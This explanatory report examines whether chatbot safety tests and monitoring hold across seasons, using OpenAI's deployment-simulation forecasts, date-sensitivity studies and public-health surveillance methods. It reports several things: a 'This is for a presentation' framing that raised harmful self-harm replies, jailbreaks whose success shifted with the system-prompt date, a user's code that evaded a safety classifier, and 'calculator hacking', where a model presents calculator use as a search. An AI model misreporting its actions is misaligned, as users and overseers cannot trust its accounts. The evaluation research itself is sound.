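Missing a situation matters only if the model handles it differently from the situations in the test. A model that responds well to someone who has lost a job may respond equally well to someone who has failed an exam. But small changes in context can have large effects. Stamatis and colleagues repeated a published set of harmful prompts with the added explanation "This is for a presentation", which a student might use in term time. On the prompts about suicide and self-harm, the share of harmful replies rose from 12.7 to 58.1 percent for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, barely changed for GPT-5, and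 fell from 29 to 23 percent for GPT-5.2. The added explanation is a simple way to get around a model's safeguards, so these results probably overstate the effect of an ordinary mention of exams or Christmas.

Real users also express distress in ways that test authors are unlikely to invent. One Ash user had explained a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and colors showed how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's safety classifier didn't trigger.

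Simulated users don't fully solve this problem. VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, and its current version covers only adults, according to Spring Health, which co-developed it. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians reviewed VERA-MH's simulated conversations and gave mixed ratings for realism and for how well the simulated users showed the intended level of risk and openness. Instructing a simulated user to play someone grieving at Christmas may therefore not produce a realistic conversation.

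None of these tests can measure how often failures happen, as OpenAI warns in both its cards. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic describes its single-turn grading as deliberately conservative, which helps reveal problems but would inflate an estimate of how common they are. OpenAI found that replaying recent conversations predicted large changes in real failure rates better than its challenging prompts did.

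### The "winter break" claim

In late 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy. According to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*, some noticed after Thanksgiving that it was refusing to complete tasks. One theory was that the model had learned from human writing that people do less work in December. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and said the change wasn't intentional.

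Rob Lynch, a developer, tested the theory on GPT-4 Turbo. He repeatedly gave the model the same programming task, with a system prompt that set the date in either May or December. Across 477 replies for each month, the average length was 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, about 5 percent shorter. If the date made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in four million tries.

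Ian Arawjo, an AI researcher, tried to reproduce the result and found no statistically significant difference. A replication can easily fail if it is too small. Lynch's numbers imply that reply lengths had a standard deviation of about 630 characters, so a replication would need about 140 replies for each month to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the same difference.

The larger problem is that Lynch used only one task and two months. His result is good evidence that the prompt affected the length of replies to that task, but weak evidence of a winter slump, because any two dates might produce a difference. Zahran and colleagues compared answers under pairs of ordinary dates from 2024 to 2026 and found that answer length changed by 5 to 27 percent on average, depending on the model. A 5 percent difference on one task therefore needs no seasonal explanation.

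Testing the theory properly requires many tasks and dates from the whole year. In their year-long test, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no seasonal pattern in accuracy, but they didn't measure effort or reply length, so their results don't directly rule out shorter answers in December. Changing the date affected the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B about as much as rewording the system prompt, which suggests that the model was sensitive to small changes in its instructions rather than to winter in particular.

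### The date as a test condition

The date in the system prompt can also affect safety results. Zahran and colleagues collected 786 jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, that had worked on Llama-3.2-3B when its system prompt contained the date 26 April 2026. They retried them with eight other dates from 2024 to 2026, and 68 to 85 percent still worked, depending on the date. More than half failed with at least one of the other dates, but only 2.5 percent failed with all of them.

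The experiment began with attacks that had succeeded under the April date, so changing the date could only reduce the number of successes. Some attacks that failed under the April date might have worked under another, and the experiment didn't count those, so its results don't show that the model was safer on the other dates. Still, a developer who reruns an old attack and sees it fail can't assume that a safety update fixed the problem unless the date is the same.

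Few researchers report the date their model was given. Zahran and colleagues checked 16 accepted papers that used models whose templates insert the current date. None stated which date the model received, although 13 named the graphics processor. Evaluators can't always remove the date. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues left GPT-5.1's system prompt empty, OpenAI's servers still added the date. Outside researchers who test such a model should at least record the day of each run.

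Fixing the date makes it easier to compare two models, but the results may apply only to that date. A fixed date can also contradict the scenario. If a simulated user writes that it is Christmas Eve but the system prompt gives a date in September, the model might correct the user or treat the conversation as a test. An auditor should check for such contradictions before treating a poor reply as evidence of how the model would behave at Christmas.

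## Testing a forecast across seasons: OpenAI's deployment simulation

Deployment simulation, unlike most static evaluations, uses conversations with known dates, so an evaluator can test whether one season's conversations predict a model's failures in another. OpenAI's study of the method comes close to testing this directly. Williams and colleagues used conversations from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave, then checked the forecast against conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026. They were therefore predicting behavior in early spring from a sample that included Christmas and New Year.

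### How the replay works

The method has five steps:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the older model. For each one, keep the conversation prefix and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated search through these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Count how often each known kind of misbehavior occurs. This rate is the forecast.
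5. After release, measure the same rates in the new model's real conversations and compare.

A grader based on GPT-5 judges only the last reply in each conversation. The earlier replies come from the older model, so the replay can't show how a conversation would have gone if the new model had handled it from the start. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

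Models seldom recognize replayed conversations as tests, which is an advantage over using invented ones. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real ones and almost all traditional test items. A model might more easily recognize an invented conversation about a lonely Christmas as a test.

The sample leaves out some conversations that could matter for users at risk. It includes only conversations with the "Thinking" versions of the models, which reason before they answer, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also excludes Temporary Chats, which someone might well choose for a painful subject. The remaining 1.3 million conversations come from four periods.

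| Model | Dates | Conversations | Time of year in the northern hemisphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | 200,000 | End of summer, much of the autumn term |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | 200,000 | Late autumn |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | 200,000 | Christmas, New Year, return to school |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | 700,000 | Early spring, mostly term time |

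The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Nine concern dishonesty and similar problems, such as making up facts or lying about search results. The other 11 concern disallowed content, including hate, violence and sexual content. Three of these directly concern users at risk. "Self-harm" means unsafe help with self-harm or suicide, "mental health" means reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and "emotional reliance" means encouraging harmful dependence on the model.

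### Comparison with two simpler forecasts

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two alternatives. The simpler one was to assume that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model did. The other used Challenging Prompts, the set of difficult real prompts in OpenAI's system cards. To turn scores on these prompts into rates of misbehavior, the researchers fitted a line to the scores and real rates of three earlier models on logarithmic scales, then read off the rate for GPT-5.4's score. They did this separately for nine disallowed-content categories. The Challenging Prompts comparison doesn't cover mental health or emotional reliance.

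The simulation was better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Across three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), rates in the nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92 percent), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54 percent).

Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were on extremism. All four models had a perfect score on those prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. Without extremism, the simulation would be right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. When the smaller changes are included too, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

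None of the 13 cases involves users at risk. The rate of self-harm failures never changed by as much as a factor of 1.5 between one model and the next, and the comparison left out the other two relevant categories. The 92 percent figure is therefore evidence about hate, harassment and sexual content, and only indirectly about people in distress.

Predicting the size of a rate is harder than predicting whether it will rise or fall. In 11 of 20 categories, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rate better than the previous model's rate did, but its average score was no better. That average depends mostly on common kinds of misbehavior. For example, the result for made-up facts affected it about 700 times as much as the result for self-harm.

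The simulation predicted the new model's rate more closely than the previous model's rate did in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. Some of its advantage in the first group is automatic, because using the previous model's rate assumes no change, which works badly when the change is large. Before a release, a developer doesn't know which categories will change a lot.

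To avoid fitting the forecast to the results, the researchers publicly registered their GPT-5.4 predictions on 6 March. They improved the simulation after the release and registered their final predictions on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. They later found and corrected two errors that had favored the simulation. The corrections made its advantage over Challenging Prompts in predicting rates much less certain (the p-value rose from 0.006 to 0.047), and the researchers no longer treat that result as confirmed.

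### The forecasts for users at risk

In all three categories that concern users at risk, the simulation did worse than the assumption of no change. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5 times too high |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7 times too low |
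| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 times too low |

For self-harm, the Challenging Prompts estimate of 4.5 was also closer to the real rate. But the first two errors could be due to chance. If the forecast used about 200,000 replies, a rate of 5.5 per 100,000 means only 10 or 11 were unsafe. The 95 percent confidence interval is then about 2.4 to 9.2 per 100,000, which includes the real rate of 3.7. The mental-health forecast is based on about six unsafe replies, and its interval of roughly 1.1 to 6.5 also includes the real rate.

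Chance can't explain the error on emotional reliance. The forecast of 10.6 corresponds to about 21 cases, which gives an interval of about 6.5 to 16, far below the observed 32.1. A developer who relied on the forecast would have expected this behavior to become slightly less common, but it became two and a half times as common.

### How much of the error came from changed conversations

A forecast can be wrong because people's conversations have changed or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay the March conversations. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

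real rate / forecast = (real rate / March replay) × (March replay / forecast)

The first ratio uses the same model and conversations, so any difference comes from the simulation environment. The second uses the same model and environment but compares conversations from March with conversations from December and January, so this is the ratio that could contain a calendar effect.

Differences between the simulated environment and the real one caused the largest errors. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed this difference. They calculate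 that with a perfectly simulated environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

For emotional reliance, the total error was a factor of 3.0. Under this limit, changed conversations can account for a factor of 2.5 at most, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 1.2. Changed conversations might have caused most of the error or none of it. For self-harm and mental health, the limit is larger than the whole error, so it doesn't narrow down the cause. The two ratios can also partly cancel, so a small total error doesn't prove that the conversations stayed the same.

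The study's rates for earlier releases appear to allow the same split for self-harm. Again, the figures are per 100,000 replies.

| Model | Forecast from the previous model's conversations | Replay of the model's own conversations | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 6.2 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.3 | 6.2 | 5.0 |

Both ratios are small for GPT-5.1, but the change in conversations made a large difference for GPT-5.2. That model apparently gave unsafe replies about self-harm nearly five times as often in conversations from 11 December to 31 January as in those from 12 November to 9 December. An evaluator looking for a holiday effect might conclude from this result alone that there was one.

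However, the forecast of 1.3 represents about two unsafe replies and the 6.2 about 12. Between the same two sets of conversations, help with violent wrongdoing also rose by a factor of four and sexual content by a factor of 2.7, while hate fell by half. Distress at Christmas is unlikely to explain all these changes. The earlier replies in the two sets came from different models, and the researchers may have improved the simulation between the two replays. The real rate of self-harm failures was also slightly lower for GPT-5.2 in December and January than for GPT-5.1 in the weeks before.

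The comparison suggests caution about the factor of 2.5. That limit applies to the step from midwinter to March in one year, and changes in the conversations may have caused larger errors in the previous step.

### Changes from week to week

Williams and colleagues also found that, in the median category, rates varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. For the largest changes, new models made more difference than week-to-week variation.

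OpenAI adjusts ChatGPT while a model is in use, for example by rewriting the system prompt, and the researchers warn that such updates confound the comparison. The result therefore may not show that changes in users matter as much as changes in models.

Chance adds to the weekly variation, especially in rare categories. GPT-5's 200,000 conversations cover about 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week. At its real rate of 5.6 self-harm failures per 100,000 replies, a week's sample would contain less than one failure on average. One more failure would raise that week's rate by 7 per 100,000, which is more than the average rate.

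The weekly data for GPT-5.2 are the most interesting for a seasonal test because they cover a single model from before Christmas to the end of January. The researchers plot weekly rates but don't compare the holidays with the other weeks. That comparison would be useful for common categories, but for self-harm there would be only one or two failures a week, and detecting a 15 percent difference takes about 750 cases in each group.

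The weekly results changed the researchers' view of how far back the conversations should go. They had chosen long periods because these cover more kinds of requests and should be less sensitive to the season. They now think that using only the most recent conversations might have given a better forecast, although the system-prompt updates make this uncertain too. OpenAI also suggests using recent data to reduce errors from seasonal shifts, product changes and world events. This works when use changes gradually, but for a model released in the first week of January, the most recent conversations would be from the holidays, just before schools and offices reopened.

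### A forecast from conversations two years old

The WildChat test shows how well the method works when the conversations are a poor match for those being forecast. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) explains that volunteers contributed the WildChat conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. On average, the resulting forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9 percent of the time.

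Using conversations from different users, on a different website, two or three years earlier, made the average error about 1.4 times as large. A change of season among the same users is a smaller change, so a larger increase in the average error would be surprising.

The average may not hold for people in distress, though. Sheahan and Carroll point out that people who agree to publish their chats may avoid sensitive subjects. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, so extended conversations with someone in a crisis must be uncommon. At GPT-5.4's real rate, 100,000 replies would contain about four self-harm failures, too few to compare seasons.

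Sheahan and Carroll found that forecasts based on WildChat were worst where current use has moved furthest from the old conversations, particularly in technical work with tools. Forecasts seem least accurate when people start doing things that were rare or missing in the old data. A school holiday mostly changes the proportions of familiar requests, which reweighting can correct more easily.

### How much the four periods reveal about the calendar

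The GPT-5.4 forecast is evidence against a very large calendar effect between midwinter and early spring. If the December and January conversations had produced five times as many failures in some category as the March ones, the error from changed conversations would have exceeded 2.5, unless another change had offset it. But this study would not detect effects as small as those in US death records, where August's rate is 16 percent above December's. Even a doubling of self-harm failures could be hard to distinguish from chance.

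The long sampling period would also dilute any effect of the holidays themselves. School holidays take up perhaps 16 of the 52 days between 11 December and 31 January. If the failure rate were 50 percent higher on those days and traffic were the same every day, the period's average would be only about 15 percent higher. A rise on New Year's Day alone would barely change the average.

The real self-harm rates for GPT-5.2 in winter and GPT-5.4 in March differ by a factor of 1.4, which could be due to the season, the model, or chance. Replaying both sets of conversations with GPT-5.4 uses the same model for both periods, but any remaining difference could still reflect user growth, new features, news events, or the influence of the older model's replies on what people wrote next.

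The study also has no conversations from April to July. Those months include the main exam season in many countries and the start of the summer holidays, when US teenagers' risk usually falls. The GPT-5 sample combines the end of the summer holidays with the first months of the school year, so its average can't show a change between them. Because no part of the year appears twice, the data also can't show whether any difference recurs.

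OpenAI has kept using the method, but its later publications don't fill these gaps. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) gives forecasts based on recent GPT-5.4 conversations and warns of "temporal drifts" in the traffic and the measurement software. It doesn't include the rates measured after release, which would have extended the comparison into late spring. For GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI reported a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, which has little bearing on people who write to a chatbot in distress. The simplest addition would be to check the GPT-5.5 forecast against conversations from May and June, if OpenAI still has the data.

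## Designing tests and monitoring that follow the calendar

A developer can account for the calendar in its safety tests without writing a new benchmark. The first steps reuse conversations and grades it already has. Later steps can require millions of replies or a year of waiting, so they make sense only if the first steps show a difference.

### Choosing the groups

Separating two groups of users or requests is useful only if the model fails more often on one than on the other and their shares change over the year. If a model fails equally often on recipe and travel questions, its overall failure rate stays the same when one replaces the other in August.

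Age, country and type of request are the best candidates for grouping, although labels such as "schools closed" or "day after a public holiday" are more useful than a country's name. Coursework, work and other personal use are enough request types to start with, plus a separate group for each kind of user at risk.

Dividing the data into too many groups leaves too few cases in each. Three age bands, ten countries and five types of request make 150 groups. Detecting a 15 percent difference takes about 750 cases on ordinary days, so comparing each group separately would take over 110,000. The evaluator can avoid this by estimating failure rates for a few broad groups and using the fine groups only to measure shares of traffic, which doesn't require grading any replies.

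### Choosing the sampling window

The latest few weeks of conversations reflect the current product and its users, and OpenAI's researchers came to think that using them might have improved their forecasts. But recent conversations are a poor guide when the season is about to change, as in the last week of August.

A full year of conversations covers every season and more kinds of rare request, but the conversations are six months old on average. Conversations from the same weeks of the previous year match the season, but they were with an older model and often with different users, especially if the service is growing quickly.

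The evaluator can combine the first and third options by taking the current level from recent weeks and the seasonal change from last year:

forecast share = latest share × (last year's share in the target weeks / last year's share in the current weeks)

Suppose coursework made up 20 percent of conversations last November and 12 percent in late December. If it makes up 18 percent this November, the forecast for late December is 18 × 12/20, or 10.8 percent. The developer needs to keep only the shares from last year, so it can delete the conversations.

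The method works badly for rare groups. With 750 at-risk cases in each of last year's periods, chance alone makes the ratio uncertain by about 10 percent. With ten cases in each, the ratio could be wrong by a factor of 2.4 in either direction, so the evaluator would do better to assume no seasonal change.

### Reweighting to named days

An evaluator who has a failure rate for each group can use the same results to describe several kinds of day. The shares, rates and traffic in this example are invented. The model gives 5 unsafe replies per 100,000 on coursework and work, 20 per 100,000 on other personal requests, and 2,000 per 100,000 to users at risk.

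| | Term-time Monday | Summer weekend | 1 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coursework | 20% | 5% | 3% |
| Work | 44.8% | 39.8% | 26.7% |
| Other personal use | 35% | 55% | 70% |
| Users at risk | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Unsafe replies per 100,000 | 14.2 | 17.2 | 21.5 |
| Replies that day | 10 million | 7 million | 6 million |
| Unsafe replies that day | 1,424 | 1,207 | 1,289 |

The failure rate is 51 percent higher on 1 January than on the Monday, but there are fewer unsafe replies because there are fewer replies in total. The share of users at risk is 50 percent larger on 1 January, but they receive 18,000 replies that day, compared with 20,000 on the Monday.

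The evaluator should mark the 1 January column as provisional until real conversations from that day are available, because a September sample contains none about New Year's Eve.

### Oversampling users at risk

A random sample contains few conversations with users at risk. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. They suggest stratified sampling, which draws more of the conversations where failures are likely and then corrects for the oversampling.

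Suppose a service sends 10 million replies a day, 0.2 percent of them to users at risk, and the developer can grade 100,000. A random sample would include about 200 replies to users at risk. If a classifier flags 80 percent of the replies to users at risk and 0.1 percent of the others, it flags about 26,000 in total. The developer could grade 10,000 flagged replies and 90,000 unflagged ones. The sample would then include about 6,200 replies to users at risk.

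With the failure rates used earlier (2 percent for users at risk and 0.01 percent for everyone else), the uncorrected result would be about 133 unsafe replies per 100,000, nearly ten times the true rate. To correct it, the evaluator weights each graded reply by the number of replies it represents, which is 2.6 for a flagged reply and 111 for an unflagged one. The estimate then matches the true rate of 14 per 100,000.

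The unflagged part of the sample is the only place to find users whom the classifier missed. In this example, they account for 4,000 replies a day, but only about 36 of those are in the sample. These users may also be the hardest cases for the model, like the Ash user who wrote in a private code. OpenAI has described a sampling method called LASER that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find valuable conversations for safety evaluation. A developer who wants to estimate a rate needs a random sample alongside any such method.

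### Changing the date and closing the clinic

An evaluator can test the effect of the date in the system prompt without any traffic data. Comparing 25 December with a single day in May would repeat the weakness of the "winter break" experiment. It is better to run the same conversations under 25 December and 19 ordinary dates. If Christmas has no special effect, the chance that it gives the worst of the 20 results is one in 20, which matches the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance.

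The evaluator also varies whether help is available by writing two versions of each test conversation. In one, the user could see a counselor tomorrow, and in the other, the counselor is away until January. Graders then check whether the model suggests a service that is open or keeps recommending the counselor. Running both versions with an ordinary date and a holiday date shows whether the date still affects the model's response once the user has explained the situation.

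Using the same conversations in both versions of the test greatly reduces the number needed. Suppose closing the clinic raises the failure rate from 10 to 15 percent, because the model does worse in 7 percent of conversations and better in 2 percent. Detecting this increase would take about 280 conversations, each run twice, compared with about 680 per group if each group had different conversations. The test doesn't require traffic data, but it also doesn't measure how often users are in this situation.

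### Holding out a season

To find out whether a test from one part of the year is valid in another, the evaluator can leave out one season and forecast it from the other three. The steps are:

1. Collect conversations from all four seasons, and have a single model replay them.
2. Grade every reply with the same grader.
3. Forecast the failure rate in the held-out season from the other three, first without reweighting and then with weights that match its request mix.
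4. Compare both forecasts with the actual result, and repeat for the other seasons.

If reweighting removes the error, the season changes only the mix of groups, and the developer can keep its existing test. If a clear error remains, something has changed within the groups, and the developer needs new conversations from that season. The evaluator should record the forecasts before looking at the results, and should base them only on earlier seasons to show that the method would work before a release.

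Rarer failures need larger samples. Detecting a 50 percent increase takes about 78 failures in the sample from the ordinary period. At GPT-5.4's real failure rates, that means about 240,000 replies per season for emotional reliance and 2.1 million for self-harm. The evaluator should repeat the test in a second year before calling any difference seasonal.

### What happened to clinical models over time

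Hospitals have more experience with this problem, because researchers have tested many clinical prediction models on later patients. The results suggest that lasting changes reduce the models' performance more than seasonal changes do.

In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a hospital team in Perth studied a model that predicts which children in an emergency department will be admitted. Using data from 409,307 visits, the team compared the predicted number of admissions each day with the actual number, which averaged about 38. Without retraining, the average error rose from 2.7 beds a day in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024. Over the whole five years, the average error was 7.7 beds without retraining, 2.6 with weekly retraining and 2.7 with monthly retraining. Monthly retraining took a quarter of the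 computing that weekly retraining did.

The children's hospital also published errors by quarter. With weekly retraining, the model's errors averaged 3.2 beds in July to September and 2.1 in April to June. But July to September was the worst quarter in only two of the years from 2019 to 2023, and a single bad quarter in 2021 accounts for much of the difference. The seasonal pattern is therefore weak, whereas the model without retraining clearly got worse.

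The Perth researchers found a similar decline at a hospital that treats all ages. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026), a model trained on data from 2016 and 2017 had an average error of 7.4 beds a day over the next six years. Retraining reduced the error to 4.5 beds when done every three months and 4.0 when done every six, but the difference between the two schedules was not statistically significant. Each retraining used all the earlier data, so recent changes may have had too little influence.

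In both studies, the models remained much better at ranking patients than at predicting a total. Ranking is usually measured by the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen admitted patient than to a randomly chosen patient who went home. Without retraining, the children's model's AUROC fell only from 0.85 to 0.80, while its bed error quadrupled. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* reports that models trained on any single year from 2008 to 2017 had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88 for deaths in 2018. Similarly, an old safety test may still show which of two chatbots is safer when it no longer predicts how often either will fail.

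*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* describes yearly cycles in the errors of models that predicted flight delays and patients' waiting times less than an hour ahead, although the original data had no apparent seasonal pattern. An evaluator who checked only the mix of requests could miss such a cycle, which is a reason to hold out a season of data and measure failures directly.

For a chatbot developer, the equivalent of retraining is refreshing the sample of conversations. The hospital results support doing this every month or every few months, which would also pick up most seasonal changes without a separate seasonal test.

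### Launching before a holiday or a new term

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI checked their GPT-5.4 forecast against conversations from 7 to 21 days after release. Their GPT-5.2 sample begins on 11 December 2025. If the model launched that day, the same window would have run from 18 December to 1 January, when most schools and many offices were closed. A forecast based on November traffic could then look wrong because of the holidays, or look right because changes in the model and in its users cancelled out.

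If a developer launches a model in late August, the first check would coincide with the return to school, when teenagers' risk tends to rise. The developer might then blame the new model for an increase that would have happened anyway.

A developer can separate the effects of a new model from those of the calendar by leaving a random 5 percent of users on the old model for a few weeks. Both groups then experience the same holidays, news and school terms, so the calendar can't explain a difference between them. If that isn't possible, the developer can repeat the check a month later, when the holiday is over.

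Launch dates also affect who is available to respond to problems. If the people who review failures and can withdraw a model are on leave, a problem that would take a day to fix in November might last until January. A developer that launches in mid-December should arrange cover for at least the first three weeks, or wait until January.

### Setting a seasonal baseline

After release, the developer has to decide whether this week's number of unsafe replies or crisis flags is unusual. Public-health agencies do the same with infections. Many European agencies use a method that the statistician Paddy Farrington and colleagues published in 1996, which Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle (2014), in *Monitoring Count Time Series in R*, explain step by step:

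1. Take the counts for the same week in previous years, plus a few weeks on either side. With five years and three weeks on each side, this gives 35 counts.
2. Fit a trend, log *μ* = *α* + *βt*, where *μ* is the expected count in week *t*. Estimate *φ*, the variance of the counts divided by their mean. It is 1 if the counts vary only by chance, and usually higher.
3. Give less weight to past weeks with unusually high counts, so that old outbreaks don't raise the baseline, and fit the trend again.
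4. Predict this week's count and calculate an upper threshold *U*.
5. Raise an alarm if the actual count is above *U*.

Zareie, Poorolajal and colleagues (2023), in *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model*, give the threshold, which with a misprinted exponent corrected is

*U* = *μ* × [1 + (2/3) × *z* × √(*τ*/*μ*)]^(3/2)

Here *τ* is *φ* plus an allowance for uncertainty in the prediction, and *z* sets how often false alarms occur. Agencies typically accept a 0.5 percent chance of a false alarm each week, which makes *z* 2.58.

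Suppose a chatbot averages 340 crisis flags a week over the year, but the model predicts 400 in the first week of October and 250 in mid-July. If *τ* is 3, the October threshold is 400 × [1 + 0.667 × 2.58 × √(3/400)]^(3/2), or about 492. The table compares this seasonal baseline with a fixed one.

| Week | Baseline | Expected | Threshold | Actual | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | Seasonal | 400 | 492 | 460 | No |
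| October | Yearly average | 340 | 425 | 460 | Yes |
| July | Seasonal | 250 | 324 | 340 | Yes |
| July | Yearly average | 340 | 425 | 340 | No |

With the fixed baseline, the developer would investigate October, even though its count is normal for that month, and overlook July. The July count of 340 equals the yearly average but is 36 percent higher than usual for July.

This method works best with a longer history than chatbots have. ChatGPT launched in November 2022, so even OpenAI has less than five full years of data, and its users have changed greatly in that time. A newer version of the method makes better use of a short history by using data from every week of the year and adding a seasonal term. It can also adjust for population size, so a developer could enter the number of active users to avoid mistaking user growth for a rise in distress.

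The simplest alternative compares each week with the seven before it, so it needs almost no history. *Comparing malaria early detection methods in a declining transmission setting*, a study of 7.5 years of Ethiopian malaria data, found that methods with such short baselines caught most outbreaks but raised many false alarms because they couldn't distinguish seasonal increases from outbreaks.

Statistical models need separate terms for holidays. When Salmon and colleagues modeled a stomach infection in Germany, they added terms for the last two weeks of the year and the first two, because reporting changes around New Year. *Correcting for day of the week and public holiday effects* (Buckingham-Jeffery, Morbey and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of how a holiday can distort a seven-day average if the model doesn't account for it. English family doctors have 2,900 consultations in a normal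 week, including 696 on Monday and 522 on each other weekday. When Monday is a holiday, the Monday patients come on Tuesday instead. The seven-day average falls by up to 22 percent and then rises to 6 percent above normal, although nobody's health has changed.

Dividing each week's total by the activity expected on its particular days removed the false dip and rise. The same correction could work for a chatbot, but a chatbot doesn't close on holidays, so the developer would have to estimate the expected activity from its own data.

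If unsafe replies increase every October, a seasonal baseline will come to include the increase, which will then never trigger an alarm, however many people are affected. The developer should therefore also set a fixed limit on the number of unsafe replies, and apply it every week of the year.

### How false alarms multiply

A developer that watches 20 categories makes 1,040 weekly checks a year. With a 0.5 percent chance of a false alarm per check, it should expect about five false alarms a year. If it divides each category by ten countries and three age bands, it has 600 series and should expect about three false alarms a week.

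There may be more false alarms in practice. Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, tested the original method and two newer versions on 20 years of disease counts from England and Wales, with outbreaks inserted at known times. The false-alarm rate was 1.63 percent for the original and 0.76 to 0.87 percent for the newer versions. At those rates, 600 series would produce about ten false alarms a week with the original method and about five with either newer version.

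A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 600 series to about 0.5 percent a week, the October threshold would have to rise from 492 to 558 flags. An increase would then have to reach 40 percent, instead of 23 percent, to trigger an alert. All three versions already missed about half of the outbreaks that lasted a single week. A surge on New Year's Day could easily go unnoticed in weekly data.

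Daily monitoring finds problems sooner but raises more false alarms. In *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019) compared methods on simulated data modeled on the more than 12,000 series that England's public health agency checked every day. A method built for daily data, with terms for the weekday, month and public holidays, typically detected outbreaks two to three days earlier than the newer Farrington method. But it raised a false alarm on 4.7 percent of days without an outbreak, compared with 1.9 percent for the Farrington method. At those rates, monitoring 20 categories every day would produce about 340 false alarms a year instead of 140.

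The English agency deals with this by having people assess the alarms and act on only some of them. Enki and colleagues describe ranking alarms by how far the count exceeds the expected number, relative to the threshold. A chatbot developer could do the same, and more closely watch the three or four categories that concern users at risk.

### What California will require

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (SB 243, 2025) will require operators of companion chatbots to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year, starting on 1 July 2027. Operators must say how many times they referred a user to a crisis service in the preceding calendar year and describe their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data.

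An annual total can't show a seasonal pattern. An operator that issued 100,000 referrals every month would report 1.2 million, and so would one that issued 150,000 a month in winter and spring and 50,000 a month in summer and autumn. Several years of reports wouldn't help, because each total contains every season once. The law says the report may include "only" the listed information, so an operator would have to publish monthly figures separately.

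The totals will also be hard to interpret because, like the 988 figures, they count contacts rather than people, and they leave out anyone the chatbot failed to refer. The law doesn't require the number of users either.

A stricter earlier version of the bill would have required operators to report how often users or chatbots raised suicidal thoughts and to undergo regular third-party audits, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Monthly counts of referrals and active users, by country, would be more useful for studying calendar-driven changes and still wouldn't identify anyone.

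### Seasonal or year-round safeguards

Suppose users at risk receive 400 unsafe replies a day for nine months of the year and 460 a day for the other three, and a safeguard would halve those numbers. Used all year, the safeguard would prevent about 76,000 unsafe replies. Used only in the three worst months, it would prevent about 21,000, or 28 percent as many. Using it in three months chosen at random would prevent about 25 percent as many on average, so choosing the worst season is barely better.

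Choosing which season a safeguard should cover is also hard. Suicide deaths among US adults peak in summer, while teenagers' risk is highest during the school term. *Seasonal differences in depressive affect, worry-related sleep disturbance, and low energy* reports that symptoms among young people in the UK were highest in winter, though the difference between the four seasons could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). A safeguard limited to any one season would leave out some of these people when they most need it.

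The case for equal protection all year is therefore strong for software. Once a developer has built a better classifier or trained a safer model, running it every month costs little more. The main objection is that cautious safeguards also interrupt people who are not at risk. Using them only in the riskier months would hardly reduce that problem, because a 15 percent rise in the at-risk share barely changes the proportion of alarms that are correct.

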